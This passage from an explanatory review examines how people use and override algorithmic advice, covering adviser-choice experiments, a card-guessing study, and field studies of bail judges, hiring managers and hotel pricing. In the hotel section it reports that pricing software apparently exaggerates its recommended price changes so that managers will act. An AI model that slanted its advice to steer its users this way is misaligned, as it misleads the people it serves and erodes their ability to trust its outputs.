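For someone who cares more about friends than about achievement, the most popular kind of adviser suggested skipping the party, because friendships last longer if she doesn't overextend herself. This may mean that people want to be challenged in a way that takes their own values seriously. However, two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so anyone who wanted to hear the case for the other option had to choose the third. No adviser disagreed with the person about both values and what to do, so it is impossible to tell whether the shared values mattered or the disagreement was enough.

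The preference for disagreement disappeared when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more control. The gap between the adviser who agreed on both counts and the one who shared only their values shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of full agreement. The share of people who refused to use any adviser also rose with its control, from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. This fits the theory, in which an AI with different preferences can be useful while the person still chooses, but not once the AI chooses for her. However, Park and colleagues measured which advisers people picked, not whether those advisers led to better decisions.

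### A different meaning of alignment

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied 703 people who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red, and could then change their guess. They earned money for correct guesses. The AI had no goal that conflicted with theirs, so the experiment did not test misaligned preferences, as its title may suggest.

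"Alignment" here describes how the person's confidence and the AI's fit together. It is perfect if red never becomes less likely when both are more confident of it (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, 2026). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez weakened this alignment in one group by choosing which cards people saw. These players tended to see too few red cards when the pile contained more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it contained less. Their own confidence could then mislead them about how to adjust the AI's figure.

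The AI's probabilities were equally well calibrated in the three main groups, which had about 100 people each. But when players' first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups. In a fourth group, adjusting the AI's figures to fit people's confidence raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points. The experiment shows that an AI's information is more useful to people when its confidence is easy to combine with their own. It provides no evidence about whether people gain from an AI with different preferences.

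### The missing test

No published experiment appears to compare an aligned shortlist with a misaligned one by how well each serves the user's own preferences. Song and colleagues' evidence for the benefits of misalignment consists of proofs and simulations, including the one based on sushi rankings. The fire game used a shortlist, but the AI and the participants had the same goals. Their preferences did differ in the political experiment, which had no shortlist and did not measure what was good for each participant.

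To test this directly, researchers would need to know participants' true ranking of the options, and participants would still need to be able to make mistakes. Researchers could use payment to determine the ranking. For example, participants could look at ten routes on a map for a few seconds and earn a bonus only if they choose the shortest. Everyone would then want the shortest route, and the researchers would know which one it was, but participants would still confuse similar routes.

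Participants would first make some choices without help, to show which routes they mistake for the best. Experimenters would then randomly assign them to one of four groups. The algorithms would all be equally accurate and show two routes each time, in shuffled order to limit anchoring. If people and algorithms followed the Mallows model with a factor of 1/2, the results would be as follows.

| What participants choose from | Predicted chance of choosing the best route |
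|---|---|
| All ten routes | 50% |
| Two routes, from an algorithm with their ranking | 56% |
| Two routes, from an algorithm that keeps the best route first and reverses the rest | 74% |
| Two routes, from an algorithm that swaps the best two | 40% |

The number of routes affects how large the experiment must be. With three routes, the model predicts that the helpful misaligned algorithm beats the aligned one by less than three percentage points, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 5,000 independent choices per group. With ten routes, a little over 100 per group would be enough. If people mistook every wrong route for the best one equally often, the second and third groups should do equally well, and the theory's main prediction would fail for this task.

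Further versions could start with a smaller bonus for the second-best route and raise it step by step until the misaligned list stopped helping. They could also let participants abandon the list and choose from all ten routes again, with or without feedback on earlier choices. This would show whether people abandon a list that helps them because its second option looks absurd.

Payment determines what participants want, so this design can't show how people misjudge their own tastes. To study those mistakes, an experiment could have participants rank posters slowly and repeatedly, then some days later choose one quickly from a shortlist and take it home. Their rating of the poster after a few weeks would measure their welfare better than how closely the algorithm's ranking had matched their own.

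## Field studies of people who override algorithms

In an experiment, researchers can use payment to control what participants want. They can't do this with judges, recruiters or hotel managers at work, who often care about more than the algorithm's target. A risk score predicts missed court dates, but a judge may also care what jail does to a defendant's family. A hiring test may predict only how long someone will stay in the job, and a pricing tool is designed to raise revenue. People who override such an algorithm may want something different, be making a mistake, or know something the algorithm doesn't.

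### One record, three explanations

Suppose a tool scores each defendant's risk of missing court. It recommends releasing defendants with low scores until trial and jailing those with high scores. Grace, a judge, hears 100 cases of each kind and often overrides the tool's recommendations.

| Score | Tool recommends | Grace releases | Of those, miss court | Grace jails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | 60 | 12 (20%) | 40 |
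| High | Jail | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 |

Her record has at least three possible explanations:

- **Preference.** Many high scorers are young. Grace thinks jail harms young people more, so she accepts a higher risk with them.
- **Private information.** Grace talks to defendants and can tell who is likely to disappear. Most of the low scorers she jailed would have missed court.
- **Mistake.** Grace goes by how defendants dress, which predicts nothing. She jails low scorers who would have turned up and releases high scorers who don't.

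The record fits all three because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, or how much Grace minds jailing each of them. The sushi rankings were similarly ambiguous, since an unusual ranking could reflect a person's taste or a mistake.

### How to rule out the alternatives

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when researchers can conclude that a decision-maker makes mistakes. Researchers first need an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court if released. They can get one from other judges' decisions if the court assigns cases more or less at random.

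Suppose a more lenient judge gets 100 similar low scorers and releases 95 of them, and 19 miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed it too, the total would be 24. So if Grace had released all 100 of her low scorers, at most 24 would have missed court. Twelve of those she did release missed it, which leaves at most 12 of the 40 she jailed, or 30%.

Private information can no longer explain Grace's record. Whatever she knows, if she cares only about risk, she should release people below some level of risk and jail people above it. She released high scorers whose risk averaged 40%, so her cut-off must be at least 40%. But she also jailed low scorers whose risk averaged at most 30%, so the same cut-off would have to be at most 30%, which is impossible.

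A preference could still explain it, because Grace may use one cut-off for young people and another for everyone else. Rambachan shows that if judges may care about every recorded characteristic for its own sake, almost any record can be consistent with accurate predictions. Researchers must therefore choose which characteristics judges may care about directly, and assume that all others matter only as signs of risk. If they include age, they compare low and high scorers of the same age. If Grace's decisions still don't fit a single cut-off, they conclude that she is making mistakes.

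Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the method to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in their New York data from 2008 to 2013. They found that at least five of the 25 made systematic mistakes when they allowed preferences to depend on a defendant's race and age, and at least eight did when they allowed preferences to depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. The judges responded too little to differences in risk. Their clearest errors all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, where one might expect the decision to be easiest.

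The estimated share of judges who make mistakes also depends on what researchers assume the judges are trying to prevent. When Rambachan and Ludwig treated missed court dates and new arrests as a single outcome, the minimum share rose to 64%. When they let judges weigh missed dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, the minimum was 20% again. Researchers can detect fewer mistakes when they allow for a wider range of preferences.

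The method can also mislabel a preference as a mistake if the data leave out something judges care about. Suppose defendants who care for small children alone are more likely to miss court, and Grace is more reluctant to jail them. If the court doesn't record who has children, her compassion will look like poor prediction. Rambachan suggests researchers can also base the list of characteristics on what the law allows judges to consider. A "mistake" may then be a preference the law forbids.

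Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who made mistakes. The estimates compare weighted totals of missed court dates and jailings, where a lower total is better and the researcher chooses the weights. Using the rule only for the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants was at least as good as leaving the judges in charge, and up to 20% better in the worst case consistent with the data. Using it for every defendant could be up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. So even when judges clearly make mistakes, whether an algorithm should make all their decisions depends partly on how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

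### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

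A judge may overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more or fewer people. To remove the effect of this preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison. Because cases were assigned roughly at random, the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone.

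At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's ranking would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

"Better" here means better by the judges' legal mandate. In this city, judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence about the risk of misconduct. A judge with other concerns could do worse by that mandate and still get what she wants. Suppose that, per 100 people released, her overrides lead to 2.4 more cases of misconduct but keep five more parents at home with their children. If she would accept one more case of misconduct to keep two parents at home, the five are worth 2.5 cases to her, so she slightly prefers the result of her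 overrides.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they tested several other goals, counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, or weighting misconduct by its cost to society. They also compared defendants of the same race, age group, education or severity of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. These checks make many explanations based on preferences less likely. But Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges pursue goals outside the law, poor prediction may not be the only reason for the gap.

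The judges' inconsistency is stronger evidence of error. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The less accurate judges did worse than if they had always decided as the model predicted, which suggests that their departures from its predictions were mostly noise. The more accurate judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, probably because they made good use of private information.

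Judges also reacted to events that had little bearing on the next defendant. After a hearing for someone accused of a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The less accurate judges accounted for this reaction. A stable preference can't explain such a brief change, but a temporary fear of blame might. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. One explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly. Judges who care about blame have a goal that neither the algorithm nor the law includes.

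Other studies have found overrides that seem to help. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when officers chose closer supervision than an algorithm recommended. Closer supervision may itself prevent crime, so this doesn't show that the officers predicted better than the algorithm. The finding also leaves out what the supervision costs the state and how it burdens the parolee.

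A software fault allowed a cleaner test of whether people who override an algorithm have information it lacks. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied staff who screened reports of child maltreatment while the fault caused their tool to show some wrong risk scores. The staff appropriately overrode the tool in many of these cases. A difference in goals alone would be hard-pressed to explain this, which suggests that the staff had information about the cases that the displayed scores did not reflect.

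### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Recruiting managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, since half of the jobs that ended did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training.

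Introducing the test increased the time employees stayed by about 25%. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only because they knew more than the test, those who made the most should instead have found the best employees.

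Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants from the same pool. When managers passed over a higher-rated applicant for a red one and hired the higher-rated applicant later, that applicant stayed 12–14% longer than the red one. For green applicants passed over for yellow ones, the difference was 4%, which could be due to chance. The records don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better-rated applicants turned the job down. The main result still held when there were at least as many green applicants as hires.

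This is good evidence that private information can't explain all the exceptions, but it doesn't separate preferences from mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues' model uses a single term for both a manager's liking for certain applicants and their misjudgement of them. "Better" means better for the company, which wants employees to stay. Hoffman and colleagues also had hourly output data for about a quarter of the employees, and found no sign that exceptions raised output. But a manager who likes to hire people who share their hobbies may have been satisfied with the result. Recruiting managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so some may have had little personal reason to worry about turnover.

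### Hotel managers and exaggerated prices

In the bail and hiring studies, the people may have goals that the algorithm lacks. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) examines a case in which the algorithm's advice may be slanted. An outside company's software recommended room prices to nine hotels, whose managers decided what to charge. Both the company and the managers wanted the hotels to earn more, but only the managers had to spend time changing prices.

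Managers changed the price for a particular room and date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. When managers set a new price by hand, they made on average 72% of the recommended change. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which the software exaggerates its recommended price changes to get managers to act, and managers allow for the exaggeration. They estimate that the software inflates price changes by a factor of 1.2. If the best price for a $100 room rises to $110, the software recommends $112, and a manager who copies the recommendation charges $2 too much.

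Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration from prices and bookings, so their estimate depends on their model of the managers' behaviour. The model assumes that managers are most likely to set a price by hand when their private information contradicts the recommendation. Without this assumption, the same 72% would imply a factor of 1.39. So here too, private information and a preference gap are alternative explanations for the same data.

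The managers' decisions reduced losses from wrong prices by only an estimated 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced them by an estimated 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from more frequent price changes and 10% from removing the exaggeration. These estimates include the hotel's losses but not the manager's time, so a manager who leaves a slightly wrong price alone may be making a sensible choice by her own standard, although delegating to the software would also save her time.

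### What field data leave open

| Decision | Measure of success | Whose goal it is | What else the decision-maker may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Less misconduct at the same release rate | The law's | To spare families, or to avoid blame |
| Hiring | Longer employment | The company's | To hire people she likes |
| Hotel prices | Smaller losses from wrong prices | The hotel's | To save time |

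In all three studies, the measure of success is close to the algorithm's target. Someone who overrides the algorithm to pursue another goal will therefore tend to score worse, even if she achieves that goal. The studies show that overrides often left courts and companies worse off, but not that judges and managers did worse by their own standards.

The field studies also don't show whether people gain from an algorithm whose goals differ from theirs, because none of them compares it with an aligned one or measures success by the decision-maker's own goals. Hoffman and colleagues come closest, because they observed hiring before and after the test was introduced, but they measured the company's gain rather than the decision-makers'.

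The New York results suggest that such gains are most likely for defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, where the judges made their clearest mistakes. Few judges would want to jail someone who is almost certain to come to court, whatever else they care about. A tool with a narrow goal could therefore help many of them in these cases, while being less useful when risk has to be weighed against other concerns.

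Courts could also ask judges about their past decisions, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants about their inconsistent choices. A court could show judges pairs of their own cases that Rambachan's method suggests they ranked in the wrong order. If Grace said she had released the riskier defendant because he had a baby at home, the override would at least be consistent with a preference. If she could give no reason and wanted to reverse the decision, it would more likely be a mistake that she would have liked the algorithm to prevent.
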